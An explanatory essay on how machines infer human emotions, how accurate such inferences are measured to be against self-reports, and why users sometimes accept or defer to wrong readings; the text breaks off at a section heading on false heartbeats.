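# How errors in machine emotion inference shape user trust and dependence

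## What machine emotion inference is, and what trusting it means

Emotion inference is a machine's estimate of what a person feels, made from text, voice, face, body signals or context. Chatbots, voice assistants and wearable devices make these estimates, sometimes without showing them to anyone. The estimates can be wrong. For example, someone might type a few clipped sentences about their day to a chatbot late in the evening, and the chatbot might reply that they sound angry. When they say they're only tired, the chatbot apologises, describes them as worn out instead, and continues in a softer tone.

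The exchange has several steps, and one need not determine the next. The system makes an inference, and the user notices a *misreading*, an inference that does not match what the person reports feeling. After a correction, the user's trust rises, falls or stays the same. Some days later, perhaps over something more serious than a bad day, the user either acts on what the chatbot tells them about themselves or ignores it. The apology and the better-fitting word may leave the user feeling more understood than if the chatbot had never mentioned anger, even though they have just seen it make a mistake. Whether the system deserves any extra trust depends on how often it reads this user correctly, and one corrected mistake is very little evidence of that.

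### What goes in and what comes out

Text gives a system word choice and subject matter. A microphone adds pitch, loudness and pace, a camera adds facial movements, and a watch or ring can add heart rate or the skin's electrical conductance, which changes with sweat. Researchers often use two scales to describe the feelings these signals might reveal. *Valence* is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is. *Arousal*, which some papers call activation, is how activated or calm the person feels. Anger and tiredness are both unpleasant, so the chatbot in the example got the valence about right but the arousal badly wrong. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) point out in *What You Feel Is Not What They See* that speech conveys arousal mainly through sound and valence mainly through words. A typed message therefore lacks much of the information that might have distinguished anger from tiredness.

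Some systems output numbers. The speech models that El-Tawil and colleagues trained take a short clip and return one score for activation and one for valence, each from 0 to 1. Other systems output a label such as "angry". In a large language model, the kind of system behind current chatbots, the label is a predicted next word. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) reports experiments that included a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, that could output any word in its vocabulary. The word it produced rarely matched the one the person had reported.

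Users may also not recognise the output as an inference. 第一财经's *当AI开始捕捉人类情绪，多模态情感识别步入物理世界* (2026), a Chinese business outlet's report from that year's World Artificial Intelligence Conference, describes devices that adjust how they speak to the mood they detect, without announcing it. One exhibitor's tutoring program changes its wording and pace in response to a student's emotions. If the program classifies a student as frustrated, the student hears only a slower explanation. If the student was actually bored, the program has made no statement to object to, so the process of noticing and correcting the error never starts.

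### From a 1995 technical report to rings and earphones

Rosalind Picard, the MIT engineer who gave the field its name, described a program similar to the tutoring program in 1995. Her *Affective Computing* defined the term as "computing that relates to, arises from, or influences emotions", and one of its scenarios was a computer piano teacher that slows down when it detects frustration. A book with the same title followed in 1997. In a retrospective also titled *Affective Computing*, Picard (2010) recalled reading a newspaper article about earlier work by the inventor Manfred Clynes, who used a "sentograph" to record how people pressed an immovable button and found characteristic patterns for joy, sadness and anger.

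In her 1995 report, Picard separated a person's emotional state, which nobody else can observe directly, from emotional expression, which is whatever the person reveals, willingly or not. A computer measures expression and infers the state from it. One model she proposed for this is the hidden Markov model, in which a person is at any moment in one of a few hidden states, such as interest, distress or joy. The model assigns a probability to each move between states (from distress to joy, for instance) and, within each state, a probability to each observable sign, such as a given inflection of the voice. Given a series of observations, an algorithm finds the sequence of hidden states that best explains them. Current systems use far larger neural networks, but they still infer a probable cause from signs. Picard wrote that by "recognizing emotions" she meant measuring behaviour that corresponds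 with high probability to an underlying emotion, though product descriptions tend to omit that the link is only probable.

In 2026 people mostly encounter these systems in conversation. *AI is becoming the shoulder we cry on, and that worries me* (Vivek, 2026) reports on a study in which leading chatbots eased anger and fear better than people did, though soothing someone is a different skill from knowing what they feel. *Researchers built an AI therapist that reads your smartwatch and earbuds* (Popa, 2026) describes an experimental AI assistant from the University of Ottawa that combines heart rate, tone of speech and text to offer support before the user asks for it. Meta has patented a wearable that would record its owner all day and estimate feelings from sighs and laughter, according to *Meta patented a wearable that listens all day to guess your feelings* (Toohey, 2026). Meta's device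 is only a patent, but hardware was on show at the conference that 第一财经 covered, including a ring that turns the wearer's emotional state into digital feedback. One exhibitor's marketing chief there named customer service and car cabins among his target markets.

### Whose word counts

Calling the chatbot's reply a misreading assumes that the user decides which reading is correct. But most strangers shown the same clipped message might well call it angry, in which case the chatbot read it as other people would. Researchers therefore distinguish a *self-report label*, the person's own statement of what they felt, from an *observer label*, an outside rater's judgement of what the person appears to feel, and the two often differ.

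El-Tawil and colleagues note that self-report labels are rare, and the large collections of emotional speech typically carry only observer labels. A model trained on them learns to predict what onlookers would say. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ask whether these models capture the author's emotion or a third party's perception of it. The onlooker's view may be good enough for a film studio testing a trailer, but it isn't for a chatbot that tells a user "you sound angry", because that is a claim about the user.

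*Measuring the intensity of emotions* (2024) defends self-report on the grounds that the main criterion for whether someone has an emotion, and how strongly, is that person's experience, which nobody else can inspect. It adds that no bodily or behavioural measure yet distinguishes kinds and strengths of emotion as finely as people's own reports do. *Exploring effects of response biases in affect induction procedures* (2023) also supports self-report, but draws on the theory of constructed emotion, which holds that people build emotions by categorising variable bodily sensations. If this is right, the same emotion can come with quite different heart rates and facial expressions, and has no unique physical pattern for a sensor to detect. That theory is disputed, so the argument from private experience, which doesn't depend on it, is a safer basis for using self-report.

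Self-report is the best standard available, but it is shaky. *The Clock'N Test as a Possible Measure of Emotions* observes that the usual rating scales depend on self-awareness and that instructions and expectations can bias them. Sometimes people can't find the word for what they feel. In the customer-service chats of *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), participants labeling their own feelings occasionally chose "label not found", while the outside annotators never did. Li and colleagues asked people to label their own social media posts and found that some posts marked "neutral" contained plainly emotional language. The researchers kept even the labels they suspected of being careless, since no outsider could verify what the writer had felt. Their participants were also judging which emotions a post *expressed*, in some cases months after writing it, which is not quite the same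 as reporting a feeling while having it.

The timing of self-ratings may matter a good deal. El-Tawil and colleagues compared two collections of recordings. In one, speakers rated themselves right after each monologue. In the other, they rated themselves after re-watching the recording, and their ratings were much closer to those of observers. The researchers think the delay probably explains the difference, which is plausible because someone watching a video of themselves is partly an observer. But only the second collection consisted of acted conversations, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of delay.

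When a system shows users its inferences, it can also change the self-reports used to check them. A person who has just been told that they sound angry may start to wonder whether they are. A self-report given before the user sees the inference is therefore better evidence than agreement given afterwards.

### Who starts a correction and who finishes it

A *visible correction* is a change of reading that the user can see, whoever prompted it. Research on conversation offers a useful way to analyse such changes. In *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (1977), Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks examined a large body of recorded everyday conversation to study how people fix problems of speaking, hearing or understanding. They called this "repair" because it often occurs where nobody has made an audible mistake. Their central distinction was between starting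 a repair and completing it. Either the original speaker or someone else can start a repair, and either can supply the solution, though the attempt can also fail.

In the recordings, speakers mostly corrected their own words, usually within the same turn. Listeners who noticed a problem tended to wait, often leaving a short gap in which the speaker could fix it. When they did step in, they typically only pointed out the problem ("Who?", "All the what?") and left the speaker to correct it. The researchers called this pattern a "preference" for self-correction, meaning a feature of how conversation works rather than anyone's wish.

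Corrections to an inferred emotion differ in who starts them and who finishes them. A *system-initiated correction* is a revision that the system makes without being told it was wrong. For example, a chatbot might infer that a user is angry, then change its reading to "exhausted" when the user's next message mentions a fourteen-hour shift. A *user-prompted correction* comes after the user objects or supplies the right answer. If the user says "I'm not angry," the system still has to find a better reading. If the user says "I'm only tired," the system already has the answer, so replying "you're tired" shows that it understood the sentence but not that it can infer a mood.

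The comparison with human conversation has limits. The repairs described in 1977 concerned words, names and who was to speak next, and the speaker who made the error generally knew the correction. When a chatbot misreads a user, its error is about the listener, and it is the listener who knows the correction. One could also locate the trouble in the user's first message, which the chatbot's reply showed it had misunderstood. On that view, "no, I'm only tired" resembles what *Third turn repair* calls third position repair, in which people clear up a misunderstanding of something they said earlier. The finding that people leave many audible errors uncorrected applies more easily to chatbots, so a user's silence after "you sound angry" is poor evidence that the reading was right.

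### Trust, reliance and dependence

The standard account of trust in machines comes from engineering. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), reviewed research on autopilots, industrial controllers and similar equipment, none of which estimated anyone's feelings. They defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. Beliefs about the machine influence this attitude, which shapes an intention that may or may not lead to action. Trust in an emotion-reading system is narrower. It is the user's belief that the system will read them correctly and act in their interest. *Reliance* is acting on the system's output. An observer can record it, and it may not match what the user says about trust. Someone may trust a chatbot's readings but be too busy to consult it, or doubt them but consult it at night because nobody else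 is awake.

*Dependence* is reliance that has become hard to give up, or that replaces the user's own judgement or other people. Someone who asks a chatbot once whether a message sounds angry is relying on it, but someone who can't say how their day went without the chatbot's assessment is dependent on it. *Perceived understanding* is the user's sense of having been understood, which can be strong even when the inference was wrong.

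Lee and See's lasting contribution is the idea of *calibrated trust*, which is trust that matches what a system can do. If a chatbot reads a user's emotions correctly on six evenings out of ten, a user who treats it as right nine times in ten shows *overtrust*. One who treats it as right twice in ten shows *undertrust*, which Lee and See call distrust. Overtrust can lead to misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Undertrust can lead to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

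A single overall level of trust can still be too coarse a measure. Lee and See add *resolution*, which is how much trust changes when capability changes. If the chatbot improves from six evenings to nine and the user's trust barely changes, resolution is poor. They also add *specificity*, which is whether trust depends on the particular function and moment. A user with specific trust might accept a system's reading of valence but doubt its reading of arousal, and doubt a voice-based reading more in a crowded hall, where 第一财经's reporter found that noise made the readings less stable.

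Lee and See also sort the grounds for trust into performance (what the system does, and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). When a system misreads a user's emotion and then graciously revises its reading, the error is evidence of poor performance, but the revision can look like evidence that the system is attentive and well-intentioned, which are matters of process and purpose. They observe that people draw inferences from one ground to another. A user may therefore conclude that the system reads them well because it took their correction well, without any new evidence of accuracy.

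That slide is harder to check in emotion inference than on a ship. A crew can compare the navigation system's position with another instrument, but an inferred feeling can be checked only against the user's own report. Measured reliability also depends on whose labels count as correct. A system could match strangers' impressions on nine messages in ten and match the writers' own reports on far fewer. A user who mistook the first figure for the second would overtrust the system from the start.

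## How accurately machines infer feelings

A system's measured accuracy can depend on the labels used to score it. *Big team science reveals promises and limitations of machine learning efforts* (Coles, Perz and colleagues, 2025) compares two early studies of body signals. In one, by Picard and others, a single volunteer used exercises such as guided imagery to bring on eight emotions, and the model identified the intended emotion 81% of the time. In the other, a single volunteer looked at emotional photographs, and the researchers reported 97% accuracy for arousal. But they counted a prediction as correct whenever it fell within the range of ratings that other people had given the photographs, regardless of what the volunteer felt.

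### Scoring predictions on a scale

When a system outputs numbers, researchers in this field usually score them with the *concordance correlation coefficient*, or CCC. For predictions x and true values y,

CCC = 2 × cov(x, y) / [var(x) + var(y) + (mean(x) − mean(y))²]

The variance is the average squared distance of a set of values from their mean, and the covariance measures how much the two sets vary together. A CCC of 1 means every prediction equals the true value, 0 means no agreement, and a negative value means the two tend to move in opposite directions.

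Suppose someone reports arousal of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 on four evenings, and a system estimates 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. The ordinary correlation is 1 because the estimates rise and fall exactly with the reports, but every estimate is 0.3 too high. Both variances and the covariance are 0.05, and the squared gap between the means is 0.09, so the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) is 0.10 divided by 0.19, or about 0.53. A system with the right average but half the spread (0.25, 0.35, 0.45, 0.55) would get 0.8, and one that gave the same number every evening would get 0. The more the person's feelings vary, the less a constant error of 0.3 lowers the score.

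### What speakers feel and what listeners hear

El-Tawil and colleagues trained their main models on 237 hours of podcast speech labeled only by observers, then tested them on two self-rated collections, MuSE and IEMOCAP. MuSE has non-acted monologues of about two minutes, rated immediately. IEMOCAP has acted conversations in clips of about four seconds, rated after a replay. The table gives CCCs for an audio model on arousal and a text model on valence.

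| Collection and scale | Observers against speakers | Model against observers | Model against speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSE, arousal | −0.04 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| MuSE, valence | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| IEMOCAP, arousal | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| IEMOCAP, valence | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

On MuSE, the audio model's predictions partly tracked how aroused speakers sounded to others, but barely tracked how aroused they felt. Better engineering on the same labels would probably not have closed the gap, because the human observers didn't agree with the speakers about arousal either. On valence, the text model did about as well as the observers, and nearly all the other models also scored around 0.3.

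Speakers gave a single rating for a whole monologue, while observers rated segments of about 12 seconds, but this difference doesn't explain the result. When the researchers averaged the observers' ratings over each monologue, agreement on valence rose slightly, to 0.35, and agreement on arousal fell to −0.18. Extra training on self-reports from the other collection, IEMOCAP, didn't help much either. The best arousal score on MuSE was still only 0.13, and the audio model's valence score dropped from 0.26 to 0.04.

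The MuSE figures are probably a better guide to chatbot conversations than the higher IEMOCAP figures, because people telling a chatbot about their day aren't acting and haven't watched a replay. Actors try to make feelings audible and visible, so acted speech has less hidden emotion for a listener to miss. The replay also made the IEMOCAP speakers partly observers of themselves.

The most hopeful result is that machines inferred valence, or how positive or negative a person felt, more accurately when people talked about something that seemed to matter to them. A language model, gpt-oss-20B, rated each sample from 1 to 5 for how much its content mattered to the speaker. In the samples that mattered most, agreement with self-reported valence reached about 0.6 to 0.8. gpt-oss-20B's own inferences agreed best, at 0.8 on MuSE and 0.7 on IEMOCAP. In samples rated 1 or 2, agreement was near zero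 on MuSE and about 0.25 on IEMOCAP.

Two things weaken the finding, although it makes sense that people express more when the subject matters to them. The same language model sorted the samples and made the best predictions, so it may have picked out passages whose wording made the feeling plain. The researchers checked a tenth of its ratings, and only for obvious errors. Important subjects may also produce more extreme feelings, good and bad, and a wider range of true values raises the CCC even if the errors stay the same size. The near-zero correlation the researchers report between significance and valence can't rule this out, because very good and very bad feelings would cancel out.

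### Twenty emotion words in a chat window

*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for typed conversation with chatbots. Eleven American adults held 200 conversations on assigned topics, such as debt, siblings or dating, with language models whose identity the researchers withheld. When participants' moods shifted or a feeling was strong, they could tag that turn with one or more of 20 emotion words and an intensity from 1 to 7. Eleven other models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then predicted the tags in each conversation, turn by turn.

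The researchers scored the predictions with F1, which combines *precision* and *recall*. Precision is the share of the model's labels that the participant also gave, and recall is the share of the participant's labels that the model predicted. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, so it is high only if both are high. Suppose a participant tags a turn "nervous" and "upset", and a model predicts "jittery", "upset" and "distressed". Precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2, and F1 is 0.4. If the model had predicted only "jittery" and "distressed", F1 would be zero, even though those labels also describe someone agitated and unhappy.

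Scores for exact labels ran from 0.11 to 0.14, and ten of the eleven models scored within 0.01 of each other. The word list is partly responsible for these low scores. It contains near-synonyms such as "scared" and "afraid" but has no word for sad, calm, bored or tired, so the person in the earlier example, who was only tired, could not have tagged their feeling accurately.

Lubrano and colleagues also calculated a version of F1 that gives partial credit for a label close to the participant's in valence and arousal. The models scored higher on this measure, at 0.23 to 0.28, but a wrong guess usually earns some credit, so the increase alone doesn't prove that they had the mood right. The scores don't prove that the models missed the mood either, because tagging was optional and a prediction on a turn the participant left blank can't earn partial credit. If a participant felt mildly irritable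 but didn't record it, a correct inference would have counted as an error. The models found 16% to 25% of the participants' tags, which is higher than their standard F1 scores and suggests that they predicted many tags nobody had given.

The differences between conversations are more informative than the absolute scores. With partial credit, the models scored lowest (0.20) when the participant's negative mood had risen by the end, compared with 0.29 when positive mood had risen. Romantic relationships were the hardest topic, which seems to conflict with the finding that inference works best on what matters to the speaker. People may write more guardedly about their love lives than they speak about other serious things, but neither study tested that.

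### A robot that described its user

In *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused*, Hong, Kulić and Tian (2026) tested emotion inference using sentences instead of labels. In the first experiment, 60 online observers watched 36 videos of a robot handing objects to people and wrote a sentence or two about the emotions each person was expressing. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a vision-language model, did the same. The researchers converted each description into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists by *cosine similarity*, which has a maximum of 1. The average similarity between the model's descriptions and the observers' was 0.86. In the second experiment, 40 people took deliveries from a robot and described their own feelings. The similarity between Gemini's descriptions and theirs was 0.69.

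Even crude descriptions score high on this scale, so these figures can't be read as 86% and 69% correct. An older system that printed only labels, such as "neutral person", averaged 0.77 against the observers' full sentences. The two figures also come from different tasks. The observers and Gemini answered the same question about a person on video, while the participants wrote about themselves, so some of the gap may come from how people write about themselves. Hong and colleagues think the gap more likely reflects the difference between how people look and how they feel, though they add that participants wrote their descriptions after the handover and may have misremembered or rationalised their first reaction. Their explanation fits the speech results, which are stronger evidence for it than this experiment.

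The second experiment also suggests that accuracy and approval can be only loosely connected. The researchers programmed the robot to stop too far away on some deliveries, so the error was a failed delivery, not a misread emotion. On its next attempt, the robot gave either a fixed apology or one that Gemini had adapted to the emotion it inferred. Of the 40 participants, 31 preferred the adapted apology. Gemini's descriptions matched the self-reports of those 31 about as closely (0.697) as those of the nine who preferred the fixed apology (0.678), and the difference was not statistically significant. Trust ratings were lower after either apology than after a delivery without mistakes.

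### When observers disagree with each other

Observers often disagree, which weakens their labels as a standard. For *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations*, Ben Khalifa, Bezançon and colleagues (2026) had four people relabel 200 utterances from each of four widely used collections, giving each utterance five labels including the original. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Average kappa was 0.43 on one collection of scenes from the sitcom *Friends*, where annotators had help from material beyond the transcript. It was only 0.14 on another *Friends* collection, which has subtler categories such as "peaceful" and "powerful". At least four of the five labels matched in only 35% of cases, mostly neutral remarks.

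Some apparent machine errors reflect disagreement among the people who labelled the data. When Ben Khalifa and colleagues accepted a prediction that matched any of the human labels, eight language models scored between 70% and 97%. This is a lenient test, because more answers count as correct when annotators disagree. Even so, the models repeatedly missed fear and disgust, usually predicting a more common emotion instead. Nobody could check the *Friends* labels against self-reports, because the speakers are fictional.

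*EmoS* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that annotators also have labelling habits. Some gave almost two labels per clip, others nearly always gave one, and some chose "neutral" when unsure. In one batch of clips, the three annotators chose identical sets of fine labels less than 8% of the time. On seven basic categories, Gemini 3 matched the final labels about 61% of the time and leaned towards "neutral". Another model, Qwen-3, reached 70% after being trained on the labels, but such training teaches a model the annotators' habits along with whatever they perceived correctly.

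### The dispute over faces

Much face-reading software takes its categories from a tradition, made famous by the psychologist Paul Ekman, which holds that a few basic emotions each have a characteristic facial expression that people recognise across cultures. In 2019 Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the evidence in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. They concluded that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would produce, but not reliably, and that people make the same faces for other reasons. For example, someone may scowl because they are concentrating.

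Alan Cowen, Disa Sauter, Jessica Tracy and Dacher Keltner answered in the same journal that a handful of basic emotions was too crude a set of categories. They argued that people express many more states, that the boundaries between these states are blurred, and that much of the information is in the voice and body. Cowen and other colleagues later used a neural network to classify 16 facial expressions in six million videos from 144 countries. They found that expressions occurred in similar situations in different parts of the world. Barrett objected that the network had learned its categories from human raters. The videos also had no self-reports, so the study links facial expressions to occasions such as weddings and sports but doesn't show what people felt.

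*Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues, 2026) compared the output of face-reading software with people's own reports of their emotions. Twenty people aged 22 to 90 each had two conversations of about five minutes with a humanoid robot and then reported how they had felt. When they reported an emotion that the software could output, the software was right 23.8% of the time. Guessing would have been right 16.7% of the time, and with so few conversations the difference could easily be due to chance. In five of the eight cases where people reported feeling attentive, the software labelled them disgusted. It had no category for attention, so it couldn't have been right, but a user would only know that the robot had mistaken their interest for disgust. Dragut and colleagues call this a "poker face" effect, in which people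 look serious while talking to a machine even if they are enjoying themselves.

A language model that analysed the same conversations was right 45% of the time, with more categories to choose from. It identified happiness in 12 cases out of 14, but may have been helped by the robot steering every second conversation towards happiness. It missed attention in seven cases out of eight and calm in seven out of nine. When someone described being frightened in the past, the model tended to infer that they were frightened now.

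The handover videos produced a similar pattern for faces. The older system, which combined a facial classifier with an object detector, gave more negative descriptions than the observers, who had seen concentration or contentment. Hong and colleagues conclude that Gemini's tone was better aligned with the observers', but by their own measure its descriptions were too positive by at least as much as the older system's were too negative. Using context seems to have prevented the mistaken readings of anger but made some descriptions too cheerful.

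### Signals from the body

Coles and colleagues ran a competition to test whether sensors on the body can detect feelings that faces and voices may hide. Thirty volunteers in Germany watched eight short videos chosen to cause fear, boredom, relaxation or amusement, and moved a joystick throughout to report valence and arousal on a 9-point grid. Meanwhile, laboratory sensors recorded their heart activity, blood flow, breathing, skin temperature, skin conductance and the activity of three muscles. Twelve teams built models to predict the joystick ratings from these recordings.

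Every model beat random guesses. In 46% of tests, the teams' models also beat a baseline that used no data from the body and always gave the average rating from the training data. Seven of the twelve teams beat this baseline on unfamiliar people, but only three did so when they trained on one of the two videos for each emotion and tested on the other. The test on a new video is closer to everyday life, where the same emotion arises in new circumstances.

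The organisers then replaced the body signals fed to three promising models with random noise. Accuracy fell in all but one of the tests, so the models were using the signals. But real signals improved the predictions by at most 0.33 points on the 9-point scale. The participants were sitting still in a laboratory with good equipment. A watch worn by someone climbing stairs records fewer signals and picks up more interference, so wearables that rely on body signals alone probably do worse, although this competition didn't test them.

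### How well people do it

These scores need a human comparison. Since the 1990s, the psychologist William Ickes and others have measured *empathic accuracy*, the ability to infer what another person is thinking and feeling. In the standard procedure, researchers film two people talking. One watches the recording, pauses it wherever they remember having a thought or feeling, and writes it down. The other watches it with the same pauses and writes a guess at each one, and raters score how closely the guesses match. Strangers typically earn about 20% of the available points, while close friends and couples earn 30% to 35%. The guessers had taken part in the conversation and could see and hear the other person. They may also have had an advantage because, as in IEMOCAP, the people they were judging reported their thoughts and feelings after watching themselves on video.

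Machines have matched or beaten strangers at inferring feelings from written text. Li and colleagues compared readers' labels for social media posts with the labels chosen by the posts' writers. A majority vote of five language models from 2024 reached an F1 of 0.40 on 28 categories, while human readers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race reached 0.32. Both had a precision of 0.38, but the models had higher recall, finding half of the emotions the writers had named, compared with 29% for the human readers. The human readers matched or beat the models on grief, sadness and curiosity.

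AttuneBench suggests the opposite. Three people predicted the participants' tags in seven of the conversations and got F1 scores of 0.17 to 0.19, while the models got 0.11 to 0.14 on the full set. Seven conversations are too few to settle whether people or models are better. One of the three turned out to have been the participant in one of the conversations, and weeks later failed to reproduce their own rating of how well the chatbot had responded. Because self-reports are noisy, even someone who inferred feelings perfectly would score below 1.

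People also miss most of what strangers feel, so a low score against self-reports is not unique to machines. Humans and machines differ more in the kinds of errors they make than in the totals. Human observers of the handovers described people as focused or content where the facial classifier labeled them negative, and most listeners would hear from a laugh that a frightening story has become a funny one. A person who keeps making such mistakes also gets puzzled looks and corrections, which software receives only if someone has built a way for it to receive them.

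### Who gets misread more

AttuneBench reports one large difference between groups of participants. Averaged over the eleven models, the partial-credit score was 0.31 for participants who reported no mental health diagnosis and 0.20 for those who reported at least one, and every model scored lower on the second group. That group had only five people, so one or two unusual participants could account for much of the gap. Lubrano and colleagues also suspect that the 20 emotion words are less suited to how these participants express emotion. A real gap would be worrying, because people with anxiety or depression have more reason than most to talk to a chatbot about their feelings.

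People's ability to infer an author's feelings depends slightly on how similar they are to the author. In the study by Li and colleagues, readers who differed from the author in at least two of age group, gender and race scored 0.28, against 0.32 for those who matched on all three. Telling the language models the author's demographic details improved their labels only marginally. The sample was entirely American and too small to show which groups the models misread most. There is even less evidence across cultures. Guo and colleagues' collection includes both Chinese and English clips, but observers, not the speakers, labelled the feelings, so it can't show whether a model misreads speakers of one language more often than the other.

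### Which errors to expect

Errors about arousal are the most common in studies that measure it separately. Speech models' estimates showed almost no agreement with what people reported immediately after speaking, and the language model in the robot conversations missed most cases of calm. Quiet states such as tiredness and absorption are hard to observe, and many label sets leave them out.

Models also misjudge the intensity of feelings. In AttuneBench, they were off by an average of 1.3 to 1.4 points on the 7-point scale, enough to mistake "moderately" upset for "quite a bit". Mixed feelings also cause errors, though the evidence is less consistent. Li and colleagues found that readers and models often missed frustration underneath gratitude, or anger alongside caring. In AttuneBench, by contrast, the models did best on conversations in which both positive and negative mood rose. But only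 eleven conversations fit that pattern, and a person can become both more excited and more nervous over half an hour without feeling the two at once.

Machines misread openly stated feelings much less often. In posts containing "happy" or "thank you", human readers and language models both agreed almost perfectly with the author. Fear and disgust seldom come up in ordinary conversation, so they add little to the total number of errors, but models often miss them when they do occur. The risk of mistaking a good feeling for a bad one depends heavily on the kind of input. Language models seldom made this mistake when people described something happy, but the face-reading software made it with people who were merely paying attention.

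## Why people accept wrong readings of their own feelings

Errors about arousal and intensity are the most common and probably among the easiest to overlook. A happy person will notice if a chatbot calls them miserable, but someone keyed up before an exam may not be sure that a watch is wrong to call them stressed. People know their own feelings better than any observer does, but imperfectly. *On Being 'Fitter, Happier, and More Productive'* (Hollis, 2018), a dissertation on devices that track mood and stress, cites an experiment in which people doing a demanding mental task relied on gender stereotypes to recall how they had felt moments before.

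A person who is unsure what they feel may treat the machine's reading as information. They may look for evidence that it is right, or suppose the machine has access to something they can't see. They may start to feel the emotion described in the reading. Or they may enjoy the conversation so much that they never consider whether the reading is accurate.

### A mood gauge that moved at random

In *Dice in the Black Box*, Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2017) built a web page with a mood gauge called the E-meter. They told participants that an algorithm was assessing how positive or negative their writing was, and asked them to describe three events from the past three days that had affected them emotionally. In fact, the gauge moved at random each time a participant typed a word of more than four letters, regardless of the word's meaning. Leaving out shorter words made it look as if the algorithm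 was skipping uninformative ones such as "the". Over the session, the gauge drifted slowly towards positive or negative.

Twelve people took part. Four came through the researchers' connections and tried early versions, and eight were volunteers from Reddit. Their median rating of the gauge's accuracy was 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate", and nearly twice as many rated it accurate as inaccurate. Springer and colleagues say the sample is far too small for a precise figure. Because of the drift, the gauge would also have ended up on the correct side by luck for roughly half of the participants in a clearly good or bad mood, so a favourable rating doesn't always mean that someone accepted a misreading.

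The participants' comments are more useful than the number because they show how people reasoned when the gauge didn't match their feelings. Many of them tested it. One typed "father" and "trust", saw the gauge rise both times, and concluded that it associated family and trust with good moods. If rises and falls are equally likely, a random gauge would rise both times in a quarter of such tests. Another participant added positive words to a gloomy paragraph, got little response, and found the lack of sensitivity "somewhat impressive". A third blamed themselves for a mismatch, writing "I did not give it enough to work with". Another first called the gauge somewhat inaccurate, then remembered that two of their three events had been very positive and concluded that it was "rather accurate".

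Springer and colleagues attribute this partly to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes and to explain away the rest. The researchers had described the gauge as intelligent, so when the gauge failed a test, participants could doubt the test instead. Similarly, when a chatbot says "you sound angry," the user can look back over the day for something irritating and will usually find it.

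People don't accept every reading, though. "Slightly accurate" is lukewarm praise. Hollis also reports that in earlier studies with colleagues, users of self-tracking systems doubted the analysis when it reflected badly on them. People probably accept flattering or harmless wrong readings more easily than insulting ones.

### Crediting the machine with hidden access

Three of the twelve E-meter participants wrote as if the gauge could detect how they really felt, despite what their words said. One rated the mood of their own writing at 3, while the gauge rated it at 1, which was more negative. They explained that the week had been emotionally challenging even though they had mostly listed minor issues, and didn't call the reading an error. For another, the gauge went "all the way bad" even though one of their three memories was pleasant. They still rated it as accurate because they weren't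 in a great mood.

In both cases the random drift seems to have matched a low mood. The participants were right about how they felt but wrong about why the gauge matched it, and a coincidence like this could make the next reading harder to doubt. In an online summary of the work, *User Perceptions of Intelligent Systems*, Springer writes that some users seemed to think the system was more accurate about their emotions than they were.

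People showed the same deference in a study of personality. In *Can an algorithm know the "real you"?*, Warshaw, Matthews and colleagues (2015) showed people profiles of their personality and values that a system called KnowMe had generated from their social media posts. Participants found the profiles "creepily accurate" and felt unqualified to change them much, because they trusted the "expert" algorithm. According to Springer and colleagues, users hesitated to correct a profile even when they disagreed with it or thought it showed them in a bad light. This is compatible with the scepticism Hollis describes, since a person can doubt a reading and still leave it uncorrected.

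KnowMe analysed real text, unlike the E-meter, so some of this trust may have been deserved. Personality is also harder to check than a current mood, because people don't feel conscientious the way they feel annoyed. And broad personality descriptions fit almost everyone. In 1948 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave all his students the same personality sketch, and on average they rated its accuracy above 4 out of 5.

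Sensors more plausibly detect something hidden from the user, because nobody can feel the electrical conductance of their own skin. *On Being Told How We Feel* (Hollis et al., 2018) surveyed 188 people and found strong interest in automatic tracking of stress and emotion. Many respondents expected such systems to measure their emotional experience objectively. Hollis's dissertation adds that most of those who wanted an emotion tracker wanted it mainly to understand themselves or to see how their mood related to other things. One wrote, "Sometimes i cannot tell even my own emotions". Someone who buys a sensor because they can't identify their own emotions has little basis for rejecting its readings.

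### When the feeling moves towards the reading

Hollis and colleagues then tested with 64 people whether a machine's interpretation could change what users said they felt. Everyone received feedback from a sensor that measured skin conductance. The researchers told one group that the signal showed they were "alert and engaged", told another that it showed they were "stressed", and gave a third no interpretation. Skin conductance rises with arousal in both pleasant and unpleasant feelings, so the signal couldn't show which description was right, and only the description made the feedback positive or negative.

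The labels significantly shifted participants' judgements of their own emotions, even though participants reported strategies for testing the system's output. Some set aside their own judgement because they believed the system had privileged information about their emotions.

This is stronger evidence than the E-meter provides, because it compares people who received different interpretations of the same kind of signal. It can't show whether people's feelings changed or only the words they chose for them. Either change would hide a misreading, because a user who has come to describe themselves as stressed has no reason to object to that label.

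A later experiment in Hollis's dissertation suggests that some kinds of framing matter much less. In it, 139 students took a difficult maths test while wearing a watch that vibrated when a handheld sensor detected a rise in skin conductance. One group read that the device's goal was to reduce stress, a second read the same and learned a breathing technique, a third read that the goal was self-knowledge, and a fourth read about no goal. Anxiety rose during the test, but neither the increase nor the stress that students reported differed reliably between the groups. The descriptions differed in the device's purpose, but all four groups had read that a vibration meant stress, so the result doesn't contradict the earlier one.

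### False heartbeats

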